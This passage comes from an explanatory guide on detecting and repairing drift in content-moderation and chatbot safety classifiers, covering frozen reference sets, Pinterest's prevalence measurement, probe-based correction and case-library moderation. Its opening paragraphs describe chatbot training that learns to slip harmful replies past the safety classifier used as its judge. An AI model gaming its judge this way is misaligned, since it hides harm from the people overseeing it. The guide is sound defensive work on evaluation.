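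If training eliminates the flagged replies and leaves the other two kinds in their original proportions, about 91 percent of replies will be refusals and 9 percent will be harmful replies that the classifier misses. The chatbot is much safer, with harmful replies down from 50 to 9 percent. But the classifier now flags no replies, so its recall on this chatbot has dropped from 90 percent to zero. If the developer also rewards helpfulness, the result could be worse, because a harmful reply that the classifier misses may receive a higher reward than a refusal.

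An evaluation with the same classifier would not reveal the problem. *Jev-as-a-Reward* avoided this by scoring the trained models' replies with a separate guard model, which works as long as the guard doesn't make the same errors as the training judge. For a similar safeguard on its own platform, the harassment team should have experts regularly label a random sample of all messages, flagged or not, and keep those labels out of enforcement and training.

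## Finding the cause of drift and repairing it

Having experts regularly label a random sample can show that a classifier has begun to make more mistakes, but not why. The policy, the labelling practice, the traffic and the classifier may all have changed since the last check. To find the cause, the team needs to have kept the old version of each so that it can change one at a time.

### A monitoring routine

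For the harassment classifier, the routine could have five parts.

1. Number every version of the policy, the labelling instructions, the prompt, the classifier and its threshold, and never edit a numbered version. Store the version numbers with each label and verdict.
2. Freeze the reference set, and record how the team sampled it so that someone can draw a comparable set later.
3. Every month, have experts label a fresh random sample of messages, including ones that the classifier passed.
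4. Every month, rescore the frozen set with both the current classifier and the stored launch version.
5. Every few months, have experts relabel some of the frozen messages, mixed in with new ones, without seeing the old labels.

Tian and colleagues describe a similar system at Pinterest, which ties each label to a fixed version of the policy. Pinterest regularly runs two checks to separate changes in content from technical faults. First, it runs its labelling model on the newest items in the reference set. A drop in quality suggests that the model can't handle new kinds of content. Second, it runs the same model and prompt on the version of the set used for the original baseline. Since neither the data nor the model has changed, a significant difference from the baseline points to a bug, a change in supporting software or randomness in how the servers run the model.

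Majumdar and colleagues suggest replacing static benchmarks with continuous data collection, because content and policies keep changing. Newly collected data would help with the first check, but the second requires items that never change, so a team should have both.

Neither check would reveal a change in the experts' own standards, so the routine includes blind relabelling. Standards may shift simply because enforcement makes clear violations rarer. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found that when clear symptoms were rare, people applied the concept of mental illness more broadly, including symptoms they had excluded when clear ones were common. The effect was small, and the shift can also go the other way. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people typically become less willing to report a target when it is rare, and that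 feedback on each answer can influence the direction of the shift.

So if the platform removes most harassment, its experts might begin to flag mild criticism or overlook threats. Neither study involved content labelling, so the team would have to measure the effect on its own experts. The team could do this by adding known violations and known look-alikes to the queue in fixed proportions, which might also reduce the shift.

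### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the harassment classifier agreed with 92 percent of expert labels at launch and 79 percent now, after the platform rewrote its policy. The team has 1,000 frozen messages and draws 1,000 fresh ones by the same method. It then changes one element per row.

| Classifier run | Messages | Expert labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | Frozen | Old policy, made at launch | 92% |
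| Today | Frozen | Old policy, made at launch | 92% |
| Today | Frozen | Old policy, made today | 92% |
| Today | Frozen | New policy, made today | 84% |
| Today | Fresh | New policy, made today | 79% |

The second row rules out a change in the classifier, and the third gives no sign that the experts now read the old policy differently. Only the policy changes in the fourth row, so the policy change caused the 8-point fall from 92 to 84 percent. Only the messages change in the last row, and that change accounts for the other 5 points. The 5-point figure is less certain because the two sets contain different messages. Sampling error alone gives it a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 8.4 points.

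The third row is easy to leave out, but without it the team would compare labels that differ in both policy and date, and could mistake a change in the experts' habits for an effect of the new policy.

The split can also depend on the order of the steps. If the new policy forbids posting home addresses, and users have begun to post more of them, the change in traffic matters mainly because the policy changed. To check, the team can also label the fresh messages under the old policy. If agreement with those labels is 91 percent, the new traffic would have lowered agreement by only 1 point without the new rule. The team should also make the same table for missed violations and for false alarms, since one can rise while the other falls.

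### Pinterest's procedure for a policy update

Tian and colleagues find out what a new policy changes before anyone modifies a classifier or a prompt. Policy specialists relabel the whole reference set under the new policy, and the team then diagrams how many items moved from each old label to each new one. Pinterest calls this the "policy delta". After adopting the policy, Pinterest scores all its labellers, both people and models, against the new labels.

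In the harassment example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 frozen messages change label. The classifier had matched the old label on 90 of them, which become errors, and had been wrong about the other 10, which become correct. The net loss is 80 messages, or 8 points. On the 900 messages whose labels stayed the same, the classifier still matches the label on 830, or 92 percent. It therefore needs to learn the new rule but hasn't become worse at applying the old ones.

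The overall score against the new labels doesn't always show when a labeller has become worse at rules that still apply, although Pinterest treats it as sufficient. Suppose a retrained classifier gets 95 of the 100 changed messages right but only 800 of the other 900. Its overall agreement rises from 84 to 89.5 percent, yet it makes 30 more mistakes than before on rules that nobody changed. The team should therefore report agreement separately for the two groups.

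Relabelling also introduces errors. Song and colleagues warn that even a well-labelled item is easy to misjudge when a small change to a clause changes the right answer. A second expert should review at least the changed items.

To save expert time, a team could have a language model label the set under both policies and send experts only the items whose labels differ, much as Chakrabarti and colleagues did to find ambiguous wording. This works only if the model responds to the edited clause, so the team should first run the policy reversal tests on it. Experts should also read a random sample of the items whose labels stayed the same.

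### Measuring harm with imperfect labellers

The number of flags is a poor guide to whether harassment is increasing, because it also changes with the threshold and the classifier. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures harm separately from enforcement. Prevalence is the share of all views on a given day that went to content violating a policy, so each violating post counts in proportion to its views.

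Each day, Pinterest draws a random sample that favours items with many views and items that its enforcement models score as risky. A language model labels the sample under the written policy. Pinterest then weights each item to cancel out its extra chance of selection. This sampling raised the share of violating items by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy, compared with sampling by views alone.

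Pinterest's prevalence estimate uses the enforcement models only to choose which items to sample, so drift in them makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation, badly degraded risk scores widened the estimate's confidence interval by 63 percent but changed its average by only about 0.2 percent. The estimate can therefore reveal a rise in harm that a drifting enforcement classifier has missed.

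Mistakes by the language model that supplies the labels do bias the estimate. Its flags come from two groups, the violations it catches and the harmless items it flags by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

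Suppose the labeller flags 3 percent of views, has a false-positive rate of 1 percent and catches 81 percent of violations. The corrected prevalence is (3 − 1) / (81 − 1) = 2 / 80, or 2.5 percent.

Now suppose that a vendor updates the labeller and its false-positive rate rises to 2 percent without anyone noticing, while the true prevalence stays at 2.5 percent. The flag rate becomes 0.81 × 2.5 + 0.02 × 97.5, or about 3.98 percent. The team still subtracts 1 percent, so its estimate is 2.98 / 80, or about 3.7 percent. The estimated prevalence has risen by almost half but the uncorrected flag rate by only a third, so the outdated correction exaggerated the false trend.

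An unnoticed loss of sensitivity has the opposite effect. If sensitivity falls from 81 to 61 percent and the false-positive rate stays at 1 percent, the flag rate drops to 2.5 percent and the estimate to about 1.9 percent. The team might wrongly conclude that harassment has fallen by a quarter.

False positives matter most when a harm is rare. At a true prevalence of 0.1 percent, a labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and a sensitivity of 90 percent produces an estimate nearly double the true figure. Measuring such a low false-positive rate takes many harmless items. In the harassment example, if the team estimates the 1 percent false-positive rate from 1,000 harmless messages, that alone adds an uncertainty of about ±0.75 percentage points to the 2.5 percent estimate. With 10,000 messages, it adds about ±0.24 points.

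Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the flag rate, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect. In the harassment example, the false-positive rate is a third of the flag rate, so the correction is needed. Dobi and colleagues also estimate both error rates on a random subset of the daily sample, because a more convenient test set may be easier or harder to label than the content users see.

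When measured prevalence jumps, Pinterest has the model label the same items again and sends the most influential positives to specialists before it accepts the rise as real. If the model caused the jump, Pinterest re-estimates the model's error rates and recalculates prevalence for the affected days. Dobi and colleagues apply these checks only to rises, because labelling errors on rare harms tend to increase measured prevalence. The harassment team should also investigate falls, because enforcement would look successful if the model began missing more harassment.

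A change of labelling model has to be treated as a change of measuring instrument. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points higher than a single human reviewer's, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points lower. Pinterest fixes the model version where it can and retests every update on the reference set. Pinterest's system has run daily for over a year, but the company keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the results.

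### Alarms between expert checks

Expert labels take time, so a team may also want an alarm that works on unlabelled traffic. The simplest kind compares the overall wording of recent messages with that of older ones. It can miss a small but serious change, such as a new way of threatening people that appears in one message in a thousand.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines such an alarm with narrower ones for attacks on identity groups, the model's uncertainty, its toxicity scores and the toxic comments it missed. The narrower alarms detected risks the overall one missed. After an alarm, the system retrains the classifier on a mix of difficult examples, a quarter of which are harmless comments it is likely to flag. On one dataset, this raised recall from 71 to 85 percent. But the experiments had labels for the identity attacks and the missed comments. A live platform would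 not have those labels at once, so the alarms that depend on them would come later or rely on weaker signs.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) presents a method that raises an alarm and corrects verdicts, usually without retraining the classifier. The method relies on information that a guard model's internal activations can contain but its verdict doesn't reflect.

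1. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, labels a set of conversations under the platform's written policy.
2. The researchers train two probes on the classifier's activations. One estimates how likely a "safe" verdict is to be right under the policy, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts.
3. If that probability is below one half, the system reverses the verdict.
4. If low probabilities become more common than they were in normal traffic, the system raises an alarm. Someone then labels a fresh sample, and the team refits the probes.

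The researchers tested three classifiers on two datasets. The table shows agreement before and after correction, first with GPT-5-Nano's labels and then with the datasets' human labels, which were not used to train the probes. The last column gives the share of unsafe items missed by the classifier that the probes caught, judged by GPT-5-Nano's labels.

| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with GPT-5-Nano | Agreement with people | Misses caught |
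|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4 → 92.6% | 89.2 → 92.2% | 70% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6 → 93.2% | 91.7 → 92.3% | 38% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7 → 92.0% | 81.3 → 91.6% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3 → 94.3% | 95.0 → 94.6% | 35% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2 → 94.5% | 98.7 → 95.7% | 29% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8 → 93.3% | 90.3 → 93.8% | 55% |

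Agreement with GPT-5-Nano rose every time, as expected, because the probes were trained on its labels. Agreement with people rose in four cases and fell in two. The people weren't applying this policy, so the falls don't prove the corrections were wrong. Still, the probes learn to apply the policy as GPT-5-Nano does, including any mistakes it makes, so a team should have its own experts label the training sample. Some gains also came with more false alarms. For example, Beaver's rate of blocking safe items on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 1.8 to 8.8 percent.

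The method did help with a rule that two of the classifiers had never learned. The policy treated a chatbot's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of violations that each classifier caught was about 12 points lower for this rule than for familiar rules. With the probes, the gap was less than 2 points.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm by gradually adding ten kinds of harm that were new to the probes into traffic classified by Llama Guard 3. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new harm made up 11.5 percent of traffic, but it also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no drift. A much simpler alarm, which only compared the classifier's recent scores with older ones, also detected the drift in all 100 runs. It was slightly slower, typically going off at 13.4 percent, but raised no false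 alarms. The repair is therefore a stronger reason to use the new method than the alarm is.

In the repair test, refitting the probes met the required standard in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 new labels across all cases. The standard allowed recall up to 5 points below its level before the drift. Among the 79 successes, recall improved in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, so some probably needed little repair. The tests that decided success were also small, and in one case that failed on 300 items, refitted probes passed on 2,820.

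After each repair, the system treated the new mixture of traffic as normal, and two of the five sequences of attacks ended with an attack that never triggered an alarm. The harassment team should therefore keep comparing current traffic with traffic from launch, as well as with last month's.

All the drift in these experiments was artificial, and the researchers tested alarms and repairs on only one classifier. The method also needs the classifier's activations, which vendors rarely provide. When it had only the classifier's score, the share of Llama Guard 3's misses it caught on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 70 to 22 percent. The alarm also can't detect a change in the policy itself, because rewriting the policy changes neither the messages nor the activations. After a rewrite, the team has to relabel examples and refit the probes.

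### Changing the precedents instead of the model

In *Case as Judge* (November 2026), Lu, Li and colleagues propose storing the policy as a library of labelled cases. Their system, CaseLaw, comes from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote).

CaseLaw first uses a language model to extract a post's main claim, topic and most suspicious phrases. A second model converts these into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar lists. CaseLaw then finds the 16 most similar cases in its library and counts each one only if its similarity to the new post meets that case's own threshold. The post gets the most common label among the cases that count, or goes to a person if none do. When the policy changes, moderators search for affected cases by meaning and keyword and relabel them, without retraining either model.

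The researchers collected 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, each labelled with one of four risk levels, and set aside 5,000 for testing. They then added four exemptions to the policy, such as one for factual discussion of a single individual, which changed the labels of 10,000 of the posts. The table gives averages over the four risk levels.

| Method | Precision and recall before | Precision and recall after |
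|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6%, 83.9% | 82.9%, 82.8% |
| Class-RAG (a trained classifier that also retrieves cases) | 79.5%, 78.6% | 66.0%, 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2%, 76.6% | 65.1%, 65.6% |

This is good evidence that correcting precedents can make verdicts follow a changed policy. However, the benchmark already contained a revised label for every post. On a live platform, moderators would have to find the affected cases themselves, and any they missed would keep biasing verdicts toward the old policy. If the 20 percent rate holds in the 40,000-case library, they would have to find about 8,000 cases.

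The library also has to be large and varied. With 1,000 cases instead of 40,000, the average F1 fell from 83.8 to 64.0 percent. It fell to 69.3 percent when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5 percent when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates.

Similarity may be too crude for a harassment policy. "Dana from accounts is a worthless parasite" and "Our mayor is a worthless parasite" are worded so similarly that each may retrieve precedents about the other. If a rule exempts public officials, the two messages must be far enough apart to receive different votes. The crossed set of two rules and two messages would test this if relabelled cases replaced the edited rule.

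The procedure for adding cases also needs a stricter check. Lu and colleagues add a batch of logged verdicts to the library if moderators agree with at least 95 percent of a sample. The rudeness detector from the earlier example was right about 960 of 1,000 messages, so its verdicts would probably pass. The library would then contain polite threats labelled as harmless, and these cases would count toward letting similar threats through. Setting a separate minimum agreement rate for each kind of violation would prevent this.

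Both methods learn the policy from labelled examples, so neither can be better than the labels. Sandoval and Topcu's probes need fewer labels and suit a team that runs its own classifier. A case library takes more work to maintain, but moderators can look up the precedents behind a verdict and correct them.

### When "safety" comes to cover more

All these repairs assume that the team still wants to measure the same thing. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened. In traditional safety engineering, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. Writers on AI now also use the word for new kinds of harm (horizontal widening), such as discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction, and for milder harm (vertical widening), such as lower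 emotional wellbeing. Individual labellers' concepts of harm differ in the same two directions.

Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the change is good or bad overall. A wider concept draws attention to harms that engineers used to overlook, but a concept that covers every bad outcome is hard to test or enforce. They compare engineering standards with recent writing on AI, so the difference they find is partly between two fields and not only a change over time. Either way, two classifiers sold as measures of "safety" may measure different constructs.

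Suppose a platform's safety policy covers threats and sexual abuse, and experts find that 2.5 percent of views violate it. Two years later, the platform expands the policy to cover content that encourages emotional dependence on a chatbot, and the figure is 4 percent. The rise isn't evidence that harm has increased, because the policy now covers more content. The team should relabel the old sample under the new policy. If the old figure becomes 3.9 percent, almost all of the rise came from the change in definition. Pinterest relabels earlier data from time to time for this reason.

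The original "safety classifier" may still measure threats and sexual abuse as well as it ever did. The platform could rename it after those two harms and build another classifier for emotional dependence, instead of retraining the original. That would preserve a measure whose validity the team has already tested.

Labellers can also widen the definition of harm without anyone deciding to, by gradually applying the same policy text to milder cases. The version history will then show no change in policy, but blind relabelling will show a change in labels. Somebody with authority over the policy has to decide whether to restore the old reading or write the new one into the policy. This decision should come before retraining, because a classifier trained on the new labels would learn the wider reading before anyone had approved it.

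### Matching the repair to the cause

Several causes can operate at once, so the team should run the confirming test before it repairs anything.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that confirms it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on frozen messages falls only under the new policy's labels | The policy changed | Compare old-policy and new-policy labels made by the same experts | Relabel, then retrain the classifier or update its prompt or case library |
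| Experts give frozen messages new labels under the same policy | Labelling practice changed | Blind relabelling, mixed in with new messages | Retrain the labellers and relabel, or rewrite the policy if the new reading is better |
| Verdicts on frozen messages change | The model, prompt, threshold or software changed | Rerun the stored launch version | Restore the old version, or validate the new one |
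| Results on frozen messages are steady, but the classifier misses more in fresh ones | Users have found new ways to cause harm | Expert labels on a random sample of passed messages | Retrain on new examples |
| Precision falls, but recall and the false-positive rate are steady | The harm became rarer | Recalculate precision with the new base rate | Raise the threshold, or send flags to people instead of hiding messages |
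| Measured prevalence jumps | The labeller's error rates changed, or harm rose | Re-estimate both error rates on recent items | Correct the affected days, or respond to the rise if it remains |
| The launch version also misses polite threats | It learned a proxy in training, so this isn't drift | Paired style test on the launch version | Retrain with polite threats and rude but harmless messages |
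| Experts keep splitting over the same kind of message | The policy is ambiguous | Compare their answers on each condition | Rewrite the policy, then relabel |
| People cite the score as evidence about harms that the policy doesn't name | The concept widened beyond the policy | Compare the claimed use with the policy text | Narrow the claimed use, or write a policy for the new harm and validate a classifier for it |
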